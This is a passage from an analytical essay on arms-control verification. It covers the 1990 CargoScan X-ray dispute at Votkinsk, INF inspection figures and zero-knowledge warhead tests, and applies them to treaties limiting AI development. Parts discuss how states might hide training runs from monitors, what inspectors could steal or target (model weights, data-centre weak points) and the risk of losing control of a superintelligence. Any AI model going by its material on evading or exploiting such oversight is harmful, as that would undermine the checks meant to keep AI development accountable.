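CargoScan did not begin routine work until 1990. According to FAS, Soviet officials first had to approve its technical documents, equipment and operating procedures, and the two governments signed an agreement covering these in December 1989. In late February the Soviets raised new objections, including some about X-ray safety and the storage of images on magnetic tape. They wanted the machine to photograph only as much of the missile as was needed to establish its dimensions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990). They later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

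On 1 March the Soviets refused to let a railcar carrying a missile out of the plant go through the scanner. The Americans watched it for eight days in a building at the gate. On 9 March Soviet officials took it away and sent out two more cars without scans, but opened a canister for the inspectors to look inside. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns. By the end of the month, FAS reports, CargoScan was working.

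The Soviets were willing to open a canister but not to allow an X-ray, which makes more sense if they were protecting the SS-25's design. An inspector who looks into a canister sees one end of a missile for a few minutes, while analysts can study a recorded image for years. The objections could also have come from plant officials who disliked the whole arrangement and wanted to delay it.

Lifflander (2015) describes the episode as a rare low point in the treaty's implementation. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that settling such disputes often depends more on whether both sides are committed to arms control than on technical matters. In March 1990 both governments expected to sign two more arms treaties that year, so they had a strong reason to settle this dispute quickly.

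### What inspectors could see

Inspectors visited many sites besides Votkinsk and its American counterpart, a Utah plant that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The figures below run to June 1994 and come from *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), published by the On-Site Inspection Agency, the US body that ran the inspections.

| Type | Purpose | By the United States | By the Soviet Union or Russia |
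|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | check each side's first declaration | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | watch the destruction of missiles and launchers | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | confirm that a site had ended its banned work | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | check declared and former sites | 105 | 105 |
| Portal monitoring | watch the gates of one plant | 290 | 279 |
| Total | | 749 | 554 |

The portal monitoring figures probably count groups of inspectors as they rotated, since both sides kept people at the gates all year. Without those figures, the totals are 459 American inspections and 275 Soviet ones. The Americans did more because the Soviet Union had more than twice as many missiles to destroy (1,846 against 846) and kept them at far more sites. The treaty allowed each side twenty short-notice inspections a year for the first three years and fifteen a year after that, and each side had used all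 105 of those allowed by June 1994.

These inspections were much narrower than "anytime, anywhere" inspections. Inspectors could choose only from an agreed list of sites, and portal monitoring was their only way to check missile factories. They had to give at least sixteen hours' notice before arriving and name the site between four and twenty-four hours after they arrived. The hosts then had an hour to stop any missiles from leaving it. Inspectors could look only into spaces and containers large enough to hold a banned item. If they wanted a photograph, the hosts took it, and each side received a copy.

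Richter explains that when inspectors found a missile the treaty allowed, they could look at its canister from outside, measure it and use a radiation detector. The permitted SS-25 carried one warhead and the banned SS-20 three, so their radiation differed. According to FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team measured both types at Soviet bases in the summer of 1989 to set a standard for later readings. Even this fairly discreet test required the Soviet Union to reveal something about a permitted missile.

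The narrower rules also made some cheating easier to hide, as American officials understood when they proposed them. In March 1990 it emerged that East Germany had 24 SS-23s, a shorter-range missile that the treaty banned for the two superpowers. Moscow said it did not have to declare them because it had handed them over before the treaty took effect, but this did not satisfy Washington. The inspections also ended after thirteen years. *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*, from RUSI, a London defence institute, identifies this as a gap in the later dispute over whether Russia had built a banned missile, because the treaty no longer let the United States demand an inspection.

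### Whether the risk fell or Moscow judged it differently

Safer procedures explain Washington's behavior better than changed politics do. The Reagan administration rejected broad inspections because of what they would expose, but soon accepted narrow ones. Its secrets had not changed, and it still distrusted the Soviet Union. This is roughly what Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts.

However, Moscow began to accept inspections before it could have known much about the narrow version. In late summer 1986, Shevardnadze was telling military leaders that the inspections the Americans wanted were "harmless enough". In August, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political body, debated inspections of troop movements rather than missiles. Western governments were seeking these inspections at a Stockholm conference on reducing the risk of war in Europe.

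Coe and Vaynman take their account of the meeting from the historian Robert Service. Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation in Stockholm, argued that inspections would also let the Soviet Union learn about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were, and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK On-Site Checks in Breakthrough at Talks* reported that Grinevsky soon told the conference his government could accept on-site inspections. Hotta's *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (2021) attributes the concession to Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Grinevsky, who together suppressed opposition from the military and the KGB.

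Soviet officials soon applied the same thinking to missiles. Papers from that autumn, kept by the arms adviser Vitalii Kataev, show that officials preparing for the Reykjavik summit were interested in inspecting missile factories. In 1987 the Soviet negotiator Yuli Vorontsov noted that the American plan would take inspectors only to a factory's gates, and said, "We propose that they should also be granted access inside the enterprise." If he meant it, Moscow was ready to accept more exposure than the treaty eventually involved. In November 1987 the United States was still trying to keep Soviet inspectors out of some of its sites.

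Some of these Soviet offers were probably bluffs, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge. American newspapers were reporting Washington's doubts by March 1987, before Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz highly intrusive inspections in April. He may have expected a refusal, as the Americans had in earlier years. The Kataev papers are better evidence because they are earlier and Soviet officials wrote them for their own use.

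### Shame and military weakness

Coe and Vaynman conclude that Soviet leaders came to see the military's secrecy as a way to hide waste and incompetence, whose exposure would have had little effect on the balance of power. They rely partly on Shevardnadze's 1991 memoir, in which he calls the opposition to inspections "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". They take him to mean weaknesses that threatened the positions of particular officials, not ones the United States could exploit in a war.

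That reading is possible, but the words could also describe a real military danger, because an enemy who learns that a division is disorganised can exploit it. British ministers in the 1930s feared that inspectors would see how low their stocks had fallen, and Coe and Vaynman count this as a security risk. Akhromeyev had much the same fear about his divisions, yet they treat it mainly as concern for the army's reputation. Shevardnadze was also describing opponents he had defeated, so he had good reason to make their objections sound self-serving.

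In the CargoScan quarrel, Soviet officials were still trying in 1990 to limit how much of the SS-25 missile an X-ray could show. Embarrassment does not explain this either, because the SS-25 was one of the Soviet Union's most modern missiles. The officials may have decided that their troops' condition was not worth hiding, but continued to guard the design of their weapons.

If the Soviet Union accepted inspections because the procedures had become safer, then the harm from transparency, s in the formal model, fell. If it accepted them because Gorbachev's government judged the same inspections differently, only the Soviet estimate of s fell, and Soviet leaders before 1986 may have refused inspections that would have been safe.

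Moscow also had more to gain in 1987 than in the first round of talks. The Pershing IIs were now in West Germany, and Savranskaya and Blanton report in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that Gorbachev described them as "a gun pressed to our temple". Even if Moscow thought inspections were as dangerous as before, it might have accepted them to get rid of those missiles. But the missiles do not explain the concession at Stockholm, because that agreement would not have removed any of them.

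Moscow therefore seems to have agreed to inspections mainly because of Gorbachev's judgement, and both governments seem to have settled for narrow ones mainly because they feared exposure. A machine like CargoScan would probably not have persuaded the Soviet leaders of 1983, because they walked out of the talks over a different issue.

### The records that would decide it

The most useful documents would be Soviet estimates, from before and after 1985, of what Americans could learn from the same inspection. If Soviet officials still considered unrestricted access to Votkinsk dangerous in the later estimates, and approved only of inspectors who stayed at the gates, safer procedures would explain much more of the Soviet decision. If they considered even unrestricted access tolerable, the change was in Soviet judgement. Such documents probably exist, because the same two Soviet participants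 recalled that several agencies studied the question before the treaty and decided that earlier fears had been exaggerated. But Savranskaya and Blanton note that the General Staff's archives are still closed.

A full record of the August 1986 meeting would show whether Akhromeyev warned of anything besides shame, such as the exposure of war plans or targets. The Politburo kept such records. The National Security Archive's *Session of Politburo of CC CPSU* (1986) reproduces the working record of a meeting on 25 September, and the Gorbachev Foundation (2008) published a volume on the Politburo's discussions in these years.

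The dates of the instructions to the Soviet missile negotiators would also help, since they should show whether Moscow approved inspectors at Votkinsk before American experts explained how the X-ray would work. If it did, the X-ray cannot have caused the approval.

These records would show what Soviet leaders believed. To judge whether they were right, historians would also need American intelligence files on how much the inspectors at Votkinsk learned about the SS-25.

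## What inspecting AI developers could expose

An AI model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers it learns in training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Inspectors at an AI developer would be working close to the weights and could leave with a copy. This differs from the inspections at Votkinsk, where Soviet officials worried about what an X-ray would reveal of the SS-25 missile, but the Americans could take home only what they learned from the image. Developers train and run their models on compute, meaning specialised chips and the processing they do. The most advanced models need thousands of these chips, kept in large data centres.

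No inspections of this kind have taken place, so arguments about them rely on comparisons with older treaties and on plans for equipment that mostly does not exist yet.

### What an inspector would need to see

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists possible rules for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Governments might require tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and halt work on any model that posed too great a risk. They might also restrict advanced models built for military purposes. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, considers a more modest agreement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other side monitor it.

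The more an agreement says about what a model may do, the closer inspectors have to get to the model.

| What the agreement limits | What an inspector would need to see |
|---|---|
| how many advanced chips a state holds | chip inventories, every large data centre, and any sign of hidden ones |
| the size of training runs | how the chips are connected, how busy they are, the traffic between them and the program they are running |
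| models that fail safety tests | the model's answers to the tests, and proof that the tested model is the one in use |
| military models | training data, and what users ask the model to do, on military as well as civilian systems |

In each case the inspector has to establish the two things that Baker and colleagues say a state must show: that the work it declares is what it claims, and that it is doing no large-scale work elsewhere. A state that meant to cheat would either misrepresent its declared work or hide work elsewhere, whichever was easier to get away with. Inspectors who could read every program in the declared data centres, but could not find a hidden one, would learn many secrets without gaining much assurance that the state was complying.

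Satellites help find data centers, which are large and use a lot of electricity, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### The secrets at the same sites

Baker and colleagues name model weights, algorithms and data as the industry's most sensitive information. Daley adds that a rival could learn about the country as a whole, such as how quickly it can mobilise its chips and which sites are used for national security work.

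| Secret | How an inspection could leak it | What a rival would gain |
|---|---|---|
| model weights | monitoring equipment makes a copy, or an inspector bribes an employee | the finished model |
| training methods | inspectors read code or interview engineers | a cheaper and quicker way to build a comparable model |
| training data | inspectors take samples to look for banned material | data to train on, some of it private or classified |
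| customers' work | inspectors read users' requests and the model's answers | trade secrets, and personal details useful for blackmail |
| military work | inspectors see which jobs run, when and for whom | knowledge of how far the armed forces rely on AI, and for what |
| chip counts | the state hands over inventories and power readings | an estimate of how fast it could train or run new models |
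| data-centre layouts | inspectors walk round the site | the power, cooling or network equipment to sabotage or bomb |

Inspections to verify a limit on chips would mainly expose chip counts and layouts, while inspections to verify a limit on what models can do could expose the weights, the data and users' requests.

Some checks would also force developers to change where they keep model weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that the most promising way to monitor every use of a particular model is to keep its weights in a few closely watched places that are secure even against the developer's own staff. That would make theft harder, but an attacker would need to destroy fewer buildings.

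Layouts matter because AI developers could be attacked in many ways, including by hackers, saboteurs, assassins or missiles. The political scientist Karl Mueller discusses these threats in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on competition between the United States and China. Some of these methods are cheap, and an attacker can choose whichever weak point the defender has left unprotected. If an inspector noticed that a whole data centre depended on one poorly guarded substation, that information would be valuable to an attacker.

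*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests that states should be able to tolerate disclosing where their data centres are. Nearly all states have agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The comparison is good for locations, which a rival can often find anyway, but weaker for what is inside the data centres. A nuclear force can still deter an attacker if part of it survives, whereas the loss of a few transformers could stop a training run.

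Even records that look harmless could reveal a lot. Daley gives the example of a laboratory that regularly confirms that its training runs are within the rules. The timing of the confirmations may show how often it experiments. Records of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine such records with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published research, and keep them until it had better AI to analyse them.

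### Why a copied model is worse than a glimpsed missile

If an American inspector had learned everything about the SS-25 missile, the United States might have found a better way to track it or defend against it. But American firms would still have needed a factory, materials, skilled workers and several years to build a similar missile.

Someone who copies a model's weights gets the finished product. The owner still has its own copy and may not notice the theft. The thief can also train the model further to remove its safeguards or adapt it to military work. The secrets that concern Coe and Vaynman would help an inspecting state fight or out-arm its rival, while leaked weights would give it the capability that the agreement was meant to limit.

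In an invented example of the formal model, state A inspects state B and will keep the deal only if the inspections improve its prospects in a conflict by no more than about 0.21. Successful arming is worth 3 to B. If a copy of B's AI model were also worth 3 to A, inspections that leaked it would give A about fourteen times the safe limit. A would also keep the copy after B shut the inspectors out, which the formal model does not account for.

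The damage from stolen model weights has some limits. The thief needs enough chips to run the model, and the model loses value as its developer trains better ones. Some developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish the weights of their main models, so an inspector has nothing to steal there. And an agreement that only counts chips gives inspectors no reason to access the weights.

An engineer sent as an inspector could remember a clever idea about how to train a model, but a person cannot memorise the model's weights. A government should therefore scrutinise the inspectors most closely if it is worried about its training methods, and the equipment they attach to its chips if it is worried about its weights.

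### AI on the two scales

Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI combines low distinguishability with high integration, both of which make arms control difficult. Distinguishability is low because, they argue, any sign that a system is military is likely to be deep in its code, where an observer could not see it without access to the system. Integration is high because armies and companies will use AI to improve nearly everything else they have. States are therefore likely to refuse to disclose their algorithms, for fear of revealing information about other weapons and products.

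In their chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the two scholars call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They say retraining could turn a civilian AI system into a military one in hours rather than months. They also reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA, because an inspector who examined an advanced AI model might learn about many of the other systems a country relies on, whereas an inspector at a nuclear power station would not.

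What an inspection could expose depends largely on which part of AI an agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman expected warships to be easier to limit without inspectors than cyber weapons of similar effect, because a warship is large and looks unlike anything civilian. A big data centre is easy to see, like a warship, but its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones, as with a cyber weapon, because the same chips may serve researchers, paying customers, spies and soldiers. Daley similarly places data centres between missile silos, which are easy to see and recognise, and biology laboratories, where the same tank might hold vaccine or a biological weapon.

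A limit on very large training runs would require inspecting a few enormous sites, and a run takes long enough for inspectors to notice it, whereas a limit on military uses would require inspecting every system that might run a finished model. Negotiators faced the same choice with nuclear technology, where fissile material was easier to inspect than bombs.

Some limits on AI use might not need inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could restrict what others do with AI, where the effects are visible, rather than what they own. But they acknowledge that nobody could respond until the damage had been done.

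Governments could also improve AI's position on both scales. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that armed forces could make their AI easier to tell from civilian AI by running it on separate hardware and isolated networks, just as decisions about where to put missiles made them easier to tell from space rockets. But an armed force that relies on commercial models might find this expensive, and a state planning to cheat would have little reason to do it.

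### Daley's warning

Daley's argument adds to the pessimists' case because it suggests that better monitoring may not solve the problem. A state that fears what its rival could infer from its data will hand over less, which leaves the rival less sure that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement within the rival state can then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the first state's fear. Better AI speeds up this cycle because it helps a state both catch cheating and extract secrets from the data it receives.

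Each step has a precedent in nuclear arms control. In the 1963 test-ban talks, for example, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept.

But the precedents also show that governments can stop this process. They did so in 1963 by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, and at Votkinsk in 1990 by agreeing on how much of a missile an X-ray could show. Daley claims only that the problems make each other worse, and he thinks careful design could slow the process. He rightly adds that his case assumes both governments want some agreement.

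A limit on training computation could also become outdated in a way that has no close nuclear equivalent. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computation, so a training run within the agreed limit might one day produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent. Some models also improve when they spend more computation on each answer, which involves no new training run for developers to declare. Negotiators would have to keep revising the limit, and each revision could reopen the argument about what inspectors may see.

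### What AI changes in the model

AI could make arms control harder by raising three quantities in Coe and Vaynman's model: the chance that cheating succeeds before the other side responds, the gain from successful cheating, and the advantage an inspecting state gets from each increase in openness.

In the invented example, B has a 10% chance of success in each period, and being newly armed makes conflict worth 6 to B. If inspections expose nothing, A needs at least a 41% chance of detecting B's arming. That minimum rises to about 82% if B's chance of success is 15%. If the chance stays at 10% but conflict is worth 7 to B, the minimum is about 69%. With both changes, even perfect inspections are not enough.

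How quickly a state could cheat depends on what an agreement limits. Baker and colleagues note that developers usually take several months to build an advanced model, which gives a rival that can see the work time to react. Once a model exists, copying it or adapting it for war could be very quick. Daley warns that an inspection system that finds a banned run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". Speed is therefore a strong argument against limiting how states use finished models, but a weaker one against limiting training.

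### The case for accepting imperfect inspections

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the strongest reply to the pessimists. Some Americans want a national project to build superintelligence, an AI system that would vastly exceed people at nearly all mental tasks, before China does. They think whoever has it first will gain a decisive military advantage. The paper accepts this assumption for the sake of argument and tries to show that it makes racing irrational.

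If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear-armed state, that state would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI system able to overpower the world's armies would also be a deadly threat to its makers if they lost control of it, and a race would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even if the system obeyed, it would give the few people in charge enormous power over their own country. In a democracy, they could use that power to end the democratic government that the project was supposed to defend.

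Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer not to build superintelligence if it thought the other was not building it either. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for each side if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. Read in the usual order, their table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone. Holding back would then be the best choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts their text, so the two numbers are probably swapped.

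If those two numbers are swapped, a state should hold back when it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Inspections would not need to be very good to give it that much confidence. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect that states would accept "a relatively high risk of revealing some sensitive information" in return for an agreement.

They also think the risk would be lower than Vaynman and Volpe suggest. They agree that controlling AI in general is unlikely to work. But a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and nobody's economy would depend on a system that did not yet exist. States could reduce the exposure further by keeping the chips that train such systems away from those that run military AI.

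This argument is stronger on distinguishability than on integration. Nobody uses superintelligence yet, but it would be built with the same chips, code and engineers that companies already use for their commercial models, and inspectors would be examining those. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a superintelligence project would also become harder to recognise if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use far fewer chips.

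If a rival might bomb a data centre to stop the development of superintelligence, a plan of the building becomes much more valuable to that rival. Satellite pictures reveal little that is new, but inspecting the equipment inside could reveal more.

### Shared danger or a lasting monopoly

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on what a state expects to gain by racing alone. They set this payoff at 2, well below the 10 it would get from mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would hold back only if it saw at least an even chance that its rival would too. If it were worth 12, because the winner expected to control its AI and dominate everyone else, a state would race even if perfect inspections showed that its rival was holding back.

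Another of their examples shows that the more confident a state is that it can control a superintelligence, the more its inspections must reveal about its rival. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it will build. Inspections that cut the Chinese risk below 10% would make holding back the better choice. But if American leaders put their own risk of losing control at only 1%, the inspections would have to cut the Chinese risk below 1%.

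In Coe and Vaynman's model, the same dispute is over whether the savings from a deal outweigh the temptation to cheat. With faster cheating and a prize of 7, no deal was possible. Suppose each side also expects to lose a further 0.25 to accidents or unwanted war if there is no deal. A detection rate of about 51% is then enough for a deal, even if a successful cheat would escape the loss. But if the prize rises to 9, A needs a rate of about 90%, and at 9.5 a deal is again impossible. These cases differ only in what the two governments believe about the race, not in either side's inspectors or secrets.

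Daley accepts that a leading state that expected a lasting monopoly would have no reason to join even his limited agreement, because advance warning would weaken its lead. A state that expected to lose would welcome the warning. The leading state would therefore need to see a shared danger as reason enough to join, and it also has the most valuable weights and methods to lose.

The temptation to cheat on an agreement and the benefit of having one both depend partly on the assumption that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. Fearon disputes this in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, arguing that even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear force in a first strike, because nobody could rehearse the attack and the defender could use decoys, change its routines and cut its systems off from outside networks. If governments believed him, they would be less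 tempted to cheat. They would also have less to gain from an agreement, because they would have less reason to fear a pre-emptive war, though the danger of losing control of AI might remain.

Mueller argues that leaders will act on what they expect AI to do, whether or not it can do it, so he urges a state that is ahead in AI not to exaggerate the technology's military potential. He admits that companies and individuals have strong reasons to exaggerate it, because they want to encourage investment in AI.

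### How quickly rivals catch up

If rivals catch up quickly, a monopoly will not last long, so states have less reason to cheat to gain one. A stolen model is also worth less, since the thief would soon have built something similar. Vaynman and Volpe judged in 2025 that China was moving towards rough parity with the United States despite American controls on chip exports. They cited DeepSeek's models, which were competing with Western ones on important tests. They expected no long gap between the leading powers and thought even a temporary lead would be too uncertain to encourage dramatic action.

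This is a judgement about direction, not a measurement of the gap. Tests of released models also reveal little about what a developer has kept to itself. Baker and colleagues note that inspecting public products would miss systems that a state or company uses in private. Secrets may also matter even when a rival catches up quickly, because the rival may be keeping pace partly by stealing them. Katzke and Futerman expect theft to help rivals keep up with an American project, as spying helped the Soviet Union with the atomic bomb.

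Vaynman and Volpe also assume that companies will continue to announce their breakthroughs because they have strong economic reasons to. As an example, they cite Anthropic's announcement in November 2024 that it had put its Claude model in a top-secret environment to help officials assess nuclear risks. This assumption is compatible with their warning that inspections would expose valuable algorithms, because a company can advertise what its model does without explaining how it trained it. But if rivals can see that something is possible and soon find their own way to do it, keeping the secrets that inspectors might learn gives a company little more than a head start.

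Even a short head start could matter if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage is most likely to come from a sudden jump in capability through self-improvement, because rivals would see a slower rise coming and could match or stop it. After a sudden jump, a lead of a few months might become permanent, and anyone who stole the model could gain that lead. In August 2026, Daley still considered both a temporary and a lasting lead possible.

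## Whether inspections can show compliance and nothing else

Ideally, an inspector at an AI developer would learn whether a training run was within the rules and nothing about how the developer carried it out. Inspectors of chemical plants and nuclear weapons have wanted something similar for decades. Some of their methods hide secrets from the inspector, while others test an object without recording what is inside it. People designing inspections for AI have borrowed from both kinds of method.

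### Managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. The inspectors work for the treaty's organisation, not for the accuser. The accused state must let them onto the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but it can negotiate what they see there, which the treaty calls managed access.

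Hosts may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. They may insist that sample analysis show only whether a sample contains chemicals on the treaty's lists. Inspectors can then look for a nerve agent without learning the formula of a company's new pesticide. Hosts may also ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. Suppose inspectors choose five of a site's twenty buildings. If three of the twenty contain banned work, the inspectors have a 60% chance of entering at least one of those three, and they never see most of the site. If the host keeps the work in a single building, the chance falls to 25%.

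Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host that hides an object or room from inspectors must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The host might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into the room from the doorway. The treaty forbids using national security as an excuse to hide a violation, but inspectors cannot always tell why a host is hiding something.

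Managed access suits chemical inspections because most secrets at a chemical plant have little to do with chemical weapons. Inspectors looking for a nerve agent lose little when the host switches off a computer, but inspectors at an AI data centre would need to check the computers themselves. There is also little evidence of how managed access works in a serious dispute, because no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years.

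Britain and Norway have practised managed access for nuclear weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* describes two exercises held in Norway in December 2008 and June 2009, in which inspectors followed the dismantling of an imaginary warhead. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host, and Britain played the inspectors, so the exercises put no real weapon designs at risk. A source of cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, stood in for the warhead.

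### Information barriers and double trust

The June 2009 exercise also used an information barrier, equipment that measures something secret but shows the inspector only an agreed answer. This one measured radiation and reported only whether cobalt-60 was present. According to a UK Government presentation (2012), the two countries each built a prototype from a shared design and completed a second system in 2010. CargoScan, the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, had no such barrier.

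Detecting cobalt-60 is much easier than recognising a warhead. Britain and Norway are also allies, whereas rivals would each have reason to suspect the equipment. *Information barriers and authentication* sets out two conditions that a barrier has to meet, which together form the double trust problem. The barrier must not release secrets to the inspectors, and the inspectors must have good reason to believe that the answer on the display matches what the equipment measured.

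Precautions against one danger tend to increase the other. A host will want to keep the device under its own guard so that inspectors cannot plant a transmitter in it, but this gives the host time to tamper with it. *Challenge Measurements for Authentication* (2009) describes the inspectors' fear of a hidden switch, which would let the host make the device approve a fake warhead while the real one stayed in the arsenal. The barrier would help hide the switch, because inspectors cannot see the measurements behind it. Ordinary tests would not reveal the switch either, since the host would leave it off while they ran.

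New START avoided much of the problem by allowing only simple neutron counters. When inspectors supplied a counter, they sent it thirty days in advance, and the host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it. The host also stored it between inspections. A neutron count reveals little about a warhead's design, so it also cannot prove that the warhead is genuine.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, says that the host needs total confidence that an inspection device will not leak secrets, while the inspectors need only "appropriate" confidence that it works. This seems fair, since inspectors can repeat a doubtful test but a leak can't be undone. Even so, either side can veto the design. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes that the host supply the hardware that handles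 the secret data and the inspectors supply the program that runs on it. Neither side could then rig the whole device alone, though each would still have to check the other's part.

### A warhead test that never records the secret

An information barrier measures a secret and then hides it. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposed a test that would never record the secret. The test is based on the zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

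They explain it with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She puts the same secret number of marbles into each of two buckets, then empties one bag into each. If the buckets end up with the same total, the bags held the same number, but Bob cannot tell how many marbles came from the bags. To convince him that the buckets started out equal, Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets and lets him choose nine to examine before she empties the bags into the remaining pair.

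*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three researchers, applies a version of this to warheads. The host claims that other objects are identical to one warhead that the inspectors accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through each object to detectors on the far side. Denser parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a rough picture of the weapon's interior. The detectors used in later trials are glass tubes of gel, and each neutron that reacts with the gel leaves a visible bubble.

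The test has five steps:

1. The two sides agree on the number of bubbles that each detector would show if nothing stood in the beam, say 1,000.
2. The host, in private, preloads each detector with enough bubbles to bring the count for a genuine warhead up to 1,000.
3. The inspector decides at random which set of preloaded detectors goes behind which object.
4. The beam passes through the objects and adds more bubbles.
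5. Both sides count the totals. An object passes if every detector shows about 1,000.

The invented figures below follow three detectors.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preload | 700 | 400 | 550 |
| Bubbles added through a genuine warhead | 300 | 600 | 450 |
| Total for the genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bubbles added through a fake | 300 | 800 | 450 |
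| Total for the fake | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

The inspector sees only the total bubble counts. As Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains, a genuine warhead gives the same count as a beam with nothing in it. The inspector already knew that number and so learns only that the object matches. Chance makes the totals vary by about 32 bubbles either way, so an extra 200 would stand out.

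A dishonest host could preload Detector 2 with 200 bubbles instead of 400, so that the fake also reached 1,000. But this would work only if the inspector put those detectors behind the fake and the honest set behind the genuine warhead. Half the time the inspector would do the opposite, and Detector 2 would show 1,200 behind the fake and 800 behind the genuine warhead. A host that tried this five times would have a one in 32 chance of never being caught. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. Cheating also endangers the host's secrets, because the wrong totals show where the fake differs from the real weapon.

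The random variation in the counts could also reveal information. If the host added exactly 700 bubbles to Detector 1, only the 300 from the beam would vary by chance, and the total would typically be off by about 17. In Detector 2, where the beam adds 600, it would be off by about 24. After enough tests, an inspector could work out from the variation alone which detector sat behind the denser part. The host prevents this by preloading the detectors with a neutron beam. The preload then also varies by chance, so the total is typically off by about 32 in every detector.

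### Trials with metal blocks

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports the first laboratory trial, which used no nuclear material. The researchers arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a cover and placed seven detectors behind them. With nothing in the beam, each detector would have shown 1,191 bubbles over ten exposures. An arrangement identical to the reference passed, with variations no larger than chance would explain.

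They then tried four fakes. The test clearly caught three of them: a mirror image of the reference, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. Chance would produce a difference like the one in its counts about 1.3% of the time, which the researchers thought called for a stricter threshold or more testing. They also calculated that if a mismatch escapes notice 10% of the time, a host that presents nine fakes and one genuine warhead goes undetected in 19% of single rounds.

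The 2016 method is better at detecting shapes than at telling apart isotopes, which are forms of the same element, so a host might replace weapons-grade plutonium with the more common reactor-grade kind. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used slower neutrons, which different isotopes absorb at different energies. The host puts a filter of secret composition in the beam, instead of preloading detectors, and leaves it there for both the reference and the object under test. Using molybdenum and tungsten as substitutes for plutonium isotopes, Engel and Danagoulian rejected two objects with the wrong mixture after about five minutes of measurement each. A block of the wrong shape passed when it faced the beam but failed when they turned it by 45 or 90 degrees.

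The conventional explosive in a warhead would block nearly all of these slower neutrons, so the host would first have to take out the plutonium core. R&D World describes another design, Sandia's CONFIDANTE, whose equipment holds no secret preload, so inspectors can watch the measurement as it happens.

*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a Sandia review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, identifies a more basic difficulty. The test shows that objects are identical, so a set of empty containers would also pass. Inspectors need at least one warhead they know is real, and they have to keep track of it between inspections. One solution is to pick a weapon at random from a missile base, but inspectors would then have to visit the base.

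An honest mistake could also leak the design. In the example, suppose the beam delivers 10% too few neutrons. The genuine warhead's totals fall to 970, 940 and 955, so the shortfalls of 30, 60 and 45 are one-tenth of the secret pattern of 300, 600 and 450. In a single test, chance variation would partly hide this. If the same fault recurred in a hundred tests, the averages would reveal the pattern.

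### Counting and locating chips

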